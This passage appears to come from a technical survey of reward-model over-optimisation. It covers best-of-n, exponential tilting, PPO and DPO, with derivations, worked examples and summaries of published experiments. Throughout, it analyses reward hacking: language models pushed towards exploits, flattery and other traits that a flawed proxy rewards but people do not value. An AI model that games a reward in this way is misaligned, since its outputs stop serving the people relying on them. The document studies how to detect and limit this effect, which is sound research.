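d log π_λ(y)/dλ = r(y) − E_λ[r]

Multiplying by π_λ(y)·t(y) and summing over all responses gives

dE_λ[t]/dλ = E_λ[t·(r − E_λ[r])] = Cov_λ(t, r)

As λ increases, the true reward rises while its covariance with the proxy reward is positive and falls while that covariance is negative. The proxy reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the proxy reward never falls.

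The covariance must be computed under the tilted distribution. Testing a reward model on responses from the base model measures the covariance at λ = 0, which shows only whether the first small amount of tilting helps.

In the three-type example, t is 1 for good responses and 0 otherwise, so the covariance is the probability of a good response times (1 − E_λ[r]). The true reward starts to fall when the average proxy reward passes 1, the score of a good response.

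| Tilt strength λ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Share of exploits | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.437 | 3.2% | 0.22 |
| 3.4 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 18.7% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.393 | 58.3% | −0.22 |
| 7 | 1.92 | 0.084 | 91.6% | −0.08 |

For continuous rewards, best-of-n tilts the base model by log F with strength n−1, where F is the share of base-model responses that score lower. If n is treated as a continuous number, the same derivation shows that the average true reward changes with n at a rate equal to the covariance of the true reward t and log F among the responses best-of-n selects. The true reward can start to fall at different points under the two methods because they use the proxy reward on different scales.

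### One turning point or several

Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as the tilt gets stronger. The main condition is that a stronger setting always shifts probability towards higher proxy scores, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with the score. Best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and the exact tilted distribution all satisfy this. They claim that any bounded true reward must then improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline steadily.

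The claim is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the proxy and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

0.8ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ

This rises to 0.32 at n = 3, falls to 0.16 at n = 15, and rises again to 0.70 at about n = 255 before its final decline. The proof relies on a theorem about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign, but applies it to a function that changes with the tilt strength.

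A safe condition for best-of-n and the tilted distribution is that the average true reward at each proxy score rises to a single peak and then falls as the score increases. This describes a proxy that is reliable up to some score and misleading above it. A proxy with several unrelated flaws may not meet this condition.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose distinguishing the four patterns by the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest proxy scores. The slope at the top determines what happens for very large n, as long as it isn't zero. For a user who starts from the base model, the correct test is the sign of the covariance under that model rather than the slope at the bottom, because n = 1 covers the whole range of scores.

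HedgeTune finds the turning point using a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. A stronger reward model or a language model judge can supply the true scores. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for the setting at which the derivative of the true reward is zero. For best-of-n, this is the n at which the average of t·(1/n + log F) over winning drafts is zero. For soft best-of-n with a fixed number of drafts, HedgeTune uses the covariance of t and r within each pool, averaged over pools. The accompanying theorem instead uses the covariance over the whole output distribution, which is correct only in the limit of many drafts.

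In a constructed test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to one summarisation prompt. They made the proxy reward agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once there were around 50 or more drafts.

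HedgeTune fits one setting for later use, although the best setting can differ between prompts. It also assumes there is only one root. In the two-peak example, a root-finder could stop at n = 3 or even at the low point near n = 15. Trying many values of n on the same labelled responses would avoid this.

### A rare exploit under each method

Suppose the rare type in the running example is an exploit, with a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. All other responses score ½ on both. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

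Exact samples from the tilted distribution contain the exploit 50% of the time. Metropolis–Hastings approaches this rate from below as the number of drafts grows, so making the sampler more accurate lowers the true reward here.

Best-of-n returns the exploit at most 0.001n of the time, because of the n-fold limit described earlier. With 64 drafts, it returns the exploit 6.2% of the time. This protection comes from the exploit's rarity and holds however high its score is. It disappears as n grows, and best-of-1,000 returns the exploit 63% of the time, more often than the exact tilted distribution does.

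Training may miss the exploit at first and amplify it later. A batch of 64 responses to the prompt contains the exploit about 6% of the time, so it first appears after about 16 batches on average. The softmax model from the discussion of lost diversity, with one score for each of the two types, shows what can happen next. When the model is again trained in small steps without a KL penalty, the exploit's probability p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1−p)². About 89% of the time p takes to rise from 0.001 to 0.5 passes before it reaches 0.01. During that time, a developer who reads 100 sampled responses will probably see no exploit, or perhaps one. After that, p rises quickly. A KL penalty with the running example's β would stop the rise at 0.50, and without one p would continue towards 1.

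### An exploit that training can reach in small steps

The reverse can also happen, where training finds an exploit that best-of-n practically never returns. Suppose a base-model response shows each of ten stylistic habits, such as flattery or needless headings, independently with probability 0.1. The proxy adds the same amount for each habit. One or two habits do no harm, but a response with all ten is useless. This example is again based on reasoning rather than measurement.

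A response from the base model has all ten habits with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Best-of-1,000 therefore returns such a response at most once in ten million runs. It typically returns one with about five of the habits.

Training can move towards the full combination without ever sampling it. Each habit appears in about six responses in a batch of 64, and those responses tend to score higher, so training can raise the probability of each habit separately. Once each has a probability of 0.9, all ten appear together in 35% of responses. The exact tilted distribution also gives the full combination a probability of 35% if the reward for each habit multiplies its odds by 81, which raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. A Markov chain that rewrites part of a response at each step can also reach the full combination, by accepting rewrites that add one habit at a time.

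Best-of-n is protected because it never builds on earlier selections. Training on its winners for several rounds, as in the version of BOND that repeatedly imitates best-of-2, would remove this protection.

### Coverage and the size of the possible loss

The examples suggest that the damage depends on how far a method moves from the base model as well as on how wrong the proxy is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into bounds. They measure the proxy's quality by its mean squared error under the base model:

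ε² = E_π₀[(r − t)²]

They measure the distance of a distribution π from the base model by a coverage coefficient:

C = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)]

This is one plus the usual chi-square divergence. It is 1 for the base model and large for a distribution that puts much of its probability on responses the base model rarely writes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two:

E_π|r − t| = E_π₀[(π/π₀)·|r − t|] ≤ √(C·ε²)

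In the exploit example, the proxy is wrong by 1 on one response in 1,000, so ε² = 0.001. This proxy would look excellent in a test on base-model responses. The exact tilted distribution has C ≈ 250, so the bound on its average error is √0.25 = 0.50, and the actual average error is also 0.50.

Huang and colleagues measure methods against a comparator, which is some distribution with high true reward and coefficient C. They prove that for every method there are problems where it falls short of the comparator by at least ¼·√(C·ε²), however much compute it uses. If good responses are rare under the base model, C is large and even a fairly accurate proxy may not be enough to find them safely.

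For best-of-n, their upper bound on the shortfall has two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are

C/n + √(n·ε²)

The term C/n falls as n grows because more drafts are more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's. The term √(n·ε²) rises because best-of-n can have a coverage coefficient as high as n. The best n balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't improve on this rate in general, while their lower bound for all methods is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001.

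Tuned best-of-n reaches the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the comparator never raises any response's probability by more than a moderate factor. It is weaker when the comparator raises the probabilities of a few responses by very large factors but the average factor is small.

### Pessimism through a different penalty

Huang and colleagues propose a sampler that replaces the KL penalty with a chi-square penalty. Its target is

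π₀(y) · max{0, (r(y) − c)/b}

where b sets the strength of the penalty and c is the number that makes the probabilities add to one. The weight grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and responses that score below c get no weight. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because it limits how much the sampler can rely on high scores for responses that the base model seldom produces.

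The algorithm draws N responses from the base model to estimate c. It then applies rejection sampling to a fresh set of responses and, if it rejects them all, returns one extra response. The largest weight is about r_max/b, so the algorithm needs roughly that many responses. Under the exponential tilt, the number needed can grow as exp(r_max/β).

In the exploit example, a weight of 1,000 corresponds to β ≈ 0.072. With b set to the same number, the exploit's weight is 7.9, and the pessimistic sampler returns it 0.8% of the time instead of 50%. The two penalties aren't on a common scale, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows how differently the weights grow. The drawback is that the pessimistic sampler would still have returned the rare type only 0.8% of the time if it had been an excellent response instead of an exploit.

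With b chosen well, the pessimistic sampler's shortfall is of order √(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. Huang and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that the exponential tilt can fail to achieve this guarantee whatever the value of β. In that case the problem is the target distribution, and improving the Markov chain won't help. Once N is large enough for a given b, the pessimistic sampler's guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, but they acknowledge that true reward may still fall with N if the sampler starts out doing better than the bound.

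The best b depends on C and ε, which users don't know. Matching the lower bound also takes more drafts than tuned best-of-n uses, on the order of 1/ε rather than ε^(−2/3).

### When best-of-n is optimal after all

A year later, Adam Block, who co-wrote that analysis, partly revised its practical message in a paper with Sriraman. They argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure of success. People train reward models on comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true reward, and multiplying the proxy by 10 changes its squared error but not the output of best-of-n. They instead measure success by win rate against the base model. They define the proxy's error, e, as how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two base-model responses is better, with ties counting half.

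Under these measures, best-of-n with a tuned n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall is at most of order

n·e·log(1/e) + (the comparator's excess over a cap)

The cap limits each response's probability to n/log(1/e) times its probability under the base model. The excess is the total amount by which the comparator's probabilities exceed these limits, and best-of-n may be unable to reproduce it. No method that samples from the base model and scores the samples can do much better than best-of-n on every problem.

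The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n is suboptimal using problems in which a small set of responses has very different rewards, and such differences hardly affect win rate. They also find that tuned best-of-n is optimal for pass-or-fail rewards, where average reward and win rate are equivalent. Which result applies depends on whether how bad a failure is matters. Win rate may be the right measure for a chat assistant that people compare with a rival, but it hides the most important cases for a system in which one bad response can do serious harm.

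Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n still over-optimises when n is too large. Their remedy is to choose at random among the top-scoring 1/M of responses, which the sampler approximates by drawing N responses and returning a random one of the best N/M. The bound for best-of-n has a term that grows with n. Under this method that term becomes M·e, which stays fixed as N increases, and the loss from using finitely many responses is only about 1/N. In the exploit example with M = 20 and N = 1,000, the sampler returns the exploit 2% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. The user still has to choose M, so Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice when people don't need protection against a large n.

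They also prove that the chi-square sampler can be arbitrarily worse than this rule on win rate. They point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the chi-square sampler or needed fewer drafts.

### Penalising individual responses

Pessimism can also act on each response's score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that a penalty on the whole distribution is overly conservative in practice, because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The prediction error is usually larger for responses unlike those in the training data. Best-of-n then selects the response with the highest value of

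reward − κ · (prediction error)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and a predictor trained only on GSM8K. The table shows accuracy with 512 drafts. BigBench-Hard covers a wide range of reasoning tasks.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
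| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks. But choosing the most typical response without the reward model came within a percentage point of the combined rule on GSM8K and beat it on the other two. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding strange responses, and the experiment provides little evidence that the penalty helps users get more out of the reward model. A rule that prefers typical responses should also work less well when the best answer is unusual.

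### Soft selection and calibrated tilts

Soft best-of-n reduces reliance on the proxy without any model of its errors. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its shortfall from the best possible true reward. Their measure of the proxy's error depends on the tilt strength:

ε_λ = (1/λ) · log E_π₀[exp(λ·(r − t)²)]

For λ close to zero, ε_λ is the mean squared error, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes the largest squared error on any response. In the exploit example, it rises from 0.001 near λ = 0 to 0.31 at λ = 10 and to 1 in the limit. The bound contains a term that grows with √ε_λ and another that shrinks as 1/λ, which is the loss from not always choosing the response with the top score. Best-of-n removes this loss but exposes the user to the proxy's largest error.

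Aminian and colleagues derive a condition under which the bound for soft best-of-n is lower than the one for best-of-n. The condition compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that soft best-of-n loses less. The bounds can also be very loose. In the exploit example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no method can lose more than 1, yet the bound exceeds 1 at every tilt strength.

The experiment used a small language model, prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline.

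In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) removed sampling error by using multiple-choice questions with pictures and at most five possible answers, so they could calculate the tilted distribution and sample from it exactly. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. When they always followed the proxy, the resulting accuracy equalled the proxy's, however low it was. Because the sampling was exact, these losses came only from flaws in the reward.

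They then chose the tilt strength, and a temperature for the base model, on 200 labelled questions and tested the result on 4,041 others. As the proxy got worse, the best non-negative tilt weakened, and performance fell to about that of the model alone (63.4% with ordinary sampling, 66.1% when it always chose its most likely answer). When the proxy's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, the best tilt was negative, because the proxy's preferred answer was more likely to be wrong than a random one. Wang and colleagues note that their method, when restricted to a fixed base temperature and a non-negative tilt, is essentially HedgeTune. Both methods need true labels.

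### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty works poorly when the proxy is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. According to Khalaf and colleagues, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that training with the penalty can still end in reward hacking when the mismatch between proxy and true reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve.

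The proxy reward and the KL divergence can both look excellent when a model has hardly improved. Suppose a share p of base-model responses scores above some high level S. Moving a small share q of the model's probability onto them adds a KL divergence of at most about q·log(1/p) and raises the average proxy reward by about q·S. If p falls exponentially with S, then log(1/p) grows in proportion to S, so the KL divergence grows as fast as the proxy reward. If p = S⁻³, the KL divergence grows only as the logarithm of S. With S = 1,000,000 and q = 0.001, the average proxy reward rises by about 1,000 for a KL divergence of about 0.03, while a true reward between 0 and 1 changes by at most 0.001.

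With a tail like this, Z is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist. An actual reward model has a highest possible score, which keeps Z finite, but the tilted distribution can still put most of its probability near that score.

Errors with light tails can be harmless to the exact target. Suppose the proxy is t + u, where the error u is independent of the true reward t under the base model. If Z is finite, the weight exp(λ(t + u)) splits into a factor for t and a factor for u, so t and u stay independent after tilting. The covariance of t with the proxy is then the variance of t, which is never negative. A stronger tilt therefore never lowers the expected true reward, though most of its KL divergence may come from the error.

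Best-of-n lacks this guarantee. If t has light tails and u has heavy ones, the winner among very many drafts is almost always a response with an extreme error. As n grows, the winner's expected true reward therefore rises at first, then falls back towards the base model's average. The exact target does over-optimise in the three-type example, because the error there depends on the type of response and bad responses score highest.

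### Conditioning or training

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether it is safer to condition the base model on a high proxy score or to train it with a KL penalty. Supporters of conditioning argue that it only filters what the base model would have written anyway, so it keeps the base model's links between score and quality, whereas training pushes the score up directly and may break them. Gradient training may also make the model's outputs less diverse before the KL penalty has much effect.

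The reply is that the optimum of KL-penalised training also reweights the base model, but with a different likelihood. Conditioning on a flawed score also selects for its flaws. The early loss of diversity comes from the training process, not from its target distribution. Comparing the target distributions requires an assumption about the joint distribution of proxy and true reward.

The three-type example supports this reply. Conditioning on a proxy score of at least 1 leaves only good responses and exploits, and 99.0% of these are good. The tilted distribution with the same average proxy reward, 1.01, returns good responses 62.5% of the time. If the true rewards are swapped, so that responses with a proxy score of 1 are worthless and those with a score of 2 are good, conditioning returns good responses 1.0% of the time and the tilted distribution 19.2%. The proxy scores are identical in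 both cases, so they aren't enough on their own to tell which method is safer.

Whether best-of-n or the exact tilt does better also depends on how high the exploit scores. With the original true rewards, best-of-n can reach 94.8% good responses and the tilted distribution only 62.5%, each at its best setting. Lowering the exploit's score from 2 to 1.1 doesn't affect best-of-n, because the order of the scores stays the same, but it raises the highest share of good responses the tilted distribution can reach to 97.5%.

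## Measured curves of proxy and true reward

The turning points calculated so far depend on invented rewards. Finding the turning point for an actual reward model requires true scores for a very large number of responses, so researchers usually get those scores from a gold reward model.

### A large model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that most later work follows:

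1. A large "gold" reward model defines the true reward.
2. The base model writes pairs of responses, and the gold model's scores determine which one counts as preferred.
3. A smaller reward model learns from these labels and becomes the proxy.
4. The experimenters optimise against the proxy with increasing pressure and record both scores at each stage.

They then plot both scores against the KL divergence from the base model. The proxy score usually keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls.

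The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback. In most experiments the base model was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, and each proxy learned from 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores so that the base model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. They optimised with best-of-n and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

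The design can't detect flaws in the gold model. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a muddled sentence about potholes, which has a higher gold score of 0.55. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work.

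### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, as their measure of distance. They fitted the average gold reward with one formula for each method:

best-of-n: d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the temperature of the tilt. A larger α makes the initial rise steeper, and a larger β makes the decline start earlier.

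Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and falls back to the base model's level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to the base model's level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, a KL divergence of about 6. It then successfully predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 drafts, a divergence of about 10. Their formula for reinforcement learning has a known defect: its slope is infinite at d = 0. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well, or needed another constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

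Larger proxies over-optimised less. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the proxy, while for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size and β fell as the proxy grew. The size of the base model had much less effect on over-optimisation. A base model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold reward, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

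Gao and colleagues reported that more training data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but they found no clear law for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times hardly helped, giving a loss of 0.684 compared with 0.693 for guessing, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655.

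They attribute the rise and the decline to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Among responses whose proxy score is c above average, the true reward is then above average by

c · Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. Noise of this kind makes the gold reward rise more slowly but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are better may also reward answers far longer than any in that data.

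### What the KL penalty changed

A KL penalty raised the proxy reward that PPO reached at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward there. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made them stop earlier along it. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping and caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

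The idealised natural policy gradient would behave in a partly similar way. It passes through the same sequence of tilted distributions with or without a penalty, so the gold reward depends only on how far along the sequence the policy is. The proxy reward at a given KL divergence would therefore also be the same with and without a penalty. But in the experiment, the proxy reward was lower without a penalty, which means that unpenalised PPO had left the sequence of tilted distributions.

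In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with open models. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had from 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With these noisy labels, a KL penalty of 0.2 prevented the gold reward from falling during training, but the final gold reward was much lower than with a weaker penalty. This is compatible with the penalty acting like early stopping, since a strong enough penalty can stop a run before it reaches the peak gold reward.

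Improving the proxy worked better. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores cautiously, taking either the lowest score or the average minus a multiple of the variance. True reward then showed no decline under best-of-n up to 12,500 drafts, and a penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent a decline under PPO without noticeably reducing performance. The plain average did not prevent over-optimisation by best-of-n when the labels were noisy, because a single reward model that badly overestimates a response can still raise the average.

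### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise in reward or the same over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

The reason is that KL divergence counts every change to the model, including those that don't affect the reward. Suppose the base model opens half its responses with "Sure", independently of their reward and the rest of their content. A trained model that always opens with "Sure" but is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69 from the base model. That is slightly more than the divergence of best-of-4, although the proxy reward hasn't changed. Ten independent changes of this kind add up to 6.9, more than the divergence of best-of-1,000.

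Best-of-n changes a response's probability only according to its proxy reward, so all of the divergence comes from selecting on that reward. PPO changes the model's weights in small steps, each building on the last, and some of these changes are side effects or noise. In the experiments without a penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while best-of-n's grows only with the logarithm of n.

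The comparison also shows that the PPO-trained models did not sample from a tilted distribution. At equal KL, PPO reached a lower proxy reward than best-of-n, which reaches no higher than the tilted distribution. So PPO's measured curve of true reward against KL doesn't show what true reward an exact sampler would reach at the same KL.

The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead. PPO at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak. Best-of-n was still more efficient per unit of KL.

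### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) over-optimises even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss function with other convex functions. They used seven values of the temperature β to get different distances from the base model. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summary to the one in the dataset.

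For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With the weakest constraints on KL, models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. IPO was less prone to this than the other two.

The curve d·(α − β·log d) fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. Both fitted curves rise and then decline, but these data don't determine the exact formula.

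The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, and the 6.9-billion one much less. Under DPO, the network being trained also serves as the reward model, with an implicit reward of β·log[π_θ(y)/π₀(y)], so a larger network is also a larger proxy. Larger proxies over-optimised less in the earlier experiments too, so this result need not conflict with the earlier finding that the base model's size hardly matters.

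Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO's freedom to move probability to responses that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever training changes the probabilities of these two responses by the same factor. A model that splits its probability equally between them meets this condition, and so does a model that almost always gives the third response. In actual training, how accurately the implicit reward predicted human preferences had little relation to the model's win rate, so a developer can't use that accuracy to decide when to stop.

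### Whole curves from one pool of responses

A curve for best-of-n seems to require a separate experiment for every n, but one pool of base-model responses is enough. The experimenter draws N responses to a prompt, scores each with both reward models, and sorts them by proxy reward from lowest to highest. The response in position i wins a group of n drafts if the other n−1 all come from the i−1 positions below it. Among all groups of size n, the share it wins is

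C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's true reward by this share and adding up gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-n's true reward for any n up to N. Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues both used this method.

The same pool also gives a curve for the tilted distribution. Each response receives the importance weight

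w_i = exp(λ·r_i) / Σ_j exp(λ·r_j)

and the estimate of the true reward is the weighted average. Changing λ changes the weights but doesn't require any new responses. The table shows both sets of weights for an invented pool of four responses.

| Proxy reward | True reward | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | Tilt, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
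| 2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Estimated true reward | | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The estimate for the tilt, unlike the one for best-of-n, is biased when the pool is finite, but it converges as the pool grows. *Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* (2026) notes this for the same kind of estimator. The bias matters most under a strong tilt, when a few responses have nearly all the weight. A common check is the effective sample size, 1/Σw_i², which equals N if the weights are equal and 1 if one response has all the weight. For a large pool, it is close to N/C, where C is the target's coverage coefficient.

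For best-of-n with continuous rewards, C is n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. For tilting with normally distributed rewards, C is exp(2·KL), which grows much faster with KL. The table gives N/C for a pool of 8,192 responses.

| n | KL | N/C for best-of-n | N/C for the tilt at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 3,584 | 2,295 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 992 | 209 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 163 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 16 | below 1 |

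A value below 1 means that the pool is far too small to represent the target. The effective sample size calculated from the weights can't be used to detect this, because it is never below 1 and the pool lacks the responses that should have most of the weight. It also doesn't account for how the true reward varies, as *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes when describing the formula. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise in the curve but not the bias. The problem is smaller for rewards with a shorter upper tail than a bell curve.

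Choosing a response from the pool with these weights is the same as soft best-of-n with n = N. Under a strong tilt, the experimenter is therefore measuring soft best-of-8,192, and the curve ends at the result for ordinary best-of-8,192. An exploit with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 appears in only 8% of such pools, even if it would dominate the exact tilted distribution.

### When true scores are scarce

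All these estimates need a true score for every response in the pool. A gold model can supply a million scores, but people can't. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, need only one true score per prompt. They start from a response y that has a known true reward t(y), and from a model that predicts true rewards. For continuous proxy rewards, the estimate for a prompt is

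(average predicted reward of the best-of-n winner) + n·F^(n−1) · (t(y) − predicted reward of y)

where F is the share of base-model responses with a lower proxy reward than y. The pool supplies both the first term and F. The second term corrects the predictor's errors, so the estimate remains valid even if the predictor is poor. Since the weight n·F^(n−1) can be as large as n, precision falls as n grows. In a synthetic test, the average width of the 95% confidence interval rose from 0.052 at n = 8 to 0.455 at n = 256.

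They also recorded complete curves on GSM8K, where the true reward is whether the final answer is correct, so no gold model is needed. For each of 1,319 problems, they used 512 responses from three small language models, with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model as the proxy. The proxy reward rose with n for all three models, while accuracy peaked and then declined. The over-optimisation seen with gold reward models therefore also occurs when the true reward can be checked directly.

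To choose n from limited data, Schweisthal and colleagues calculate, for each n, a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draft. They pick the n with the highest bound, or use a single draft if no bound is above zero. With the model and proxy most prone to over-optimisation, this method made fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimated improvement.

### Why a trained model needs its own samples

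The weights for best-of-n and for the tilt depend only on the proxy rewards. A trained model's weights are the ratios π_θ(y)/π₀(y), which depend on everything that training changed. An experimenter with access to both models can calculate these ratios, but a sample from the base model may include none of the trained model's typical responses. By the rule of thumb for importance sampling, a KL divergence of 20 requires about exp(20), or 485 million, base responses per prompt.

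Experimenters therefore have to generate new responses at every stage of training and estimate the KL divergence from them. The average log-ratio is an unbiased estimate, but it is noisy and can be negative. Coste and colleagues instead average half the squared log-ratio, which is accurate only near the base model. If the log-ratios of complete responses are normally distributed, as they are when normally distributed rewards are tilted, this formula gives 60 when the true divergence is 10. They warn that their KL scales for PPO and best-of-n differ partly because of this calculation, which is another reason not to compare the two methods at equal KL.

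### How the peak grows with preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the law for data that the earlier experiments had not found. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the optimised model may move a KL divergence of K from the base model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The derivation uses a simplified problem in which each possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. The pairs to compare are fixed in advance, without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. Two separate arguments show that the gain is limited.

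The first uses only the KL budget. For any positive number s, a standard inequality between KL divergence and averages gives

gain ≤ K/s + s·σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is exactly the gain of the tilted distribution when the rewards follow a bell curve and the reward model is perfect.

The second argument uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and because the rewards are independent, the data contain no information about any other response. So the model can do no better than choose the best of the compared responses that are candidates for the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of those on average. The highest of k draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2·log k) above the mean, and a similar calculation limits the gain to σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

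To show that a model can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair to rank them completely. The model then draws about e^K of the ranked responses at random and returns the best one, which is a form of best-of-n. The gain is approximately σ√(2·min(K, log(p√(2M)))). Since log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. With noisy comparisons, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same result once M is large enough.

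The limit grows slowly with data. With p = 1, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, this means increasing the number of drafts roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

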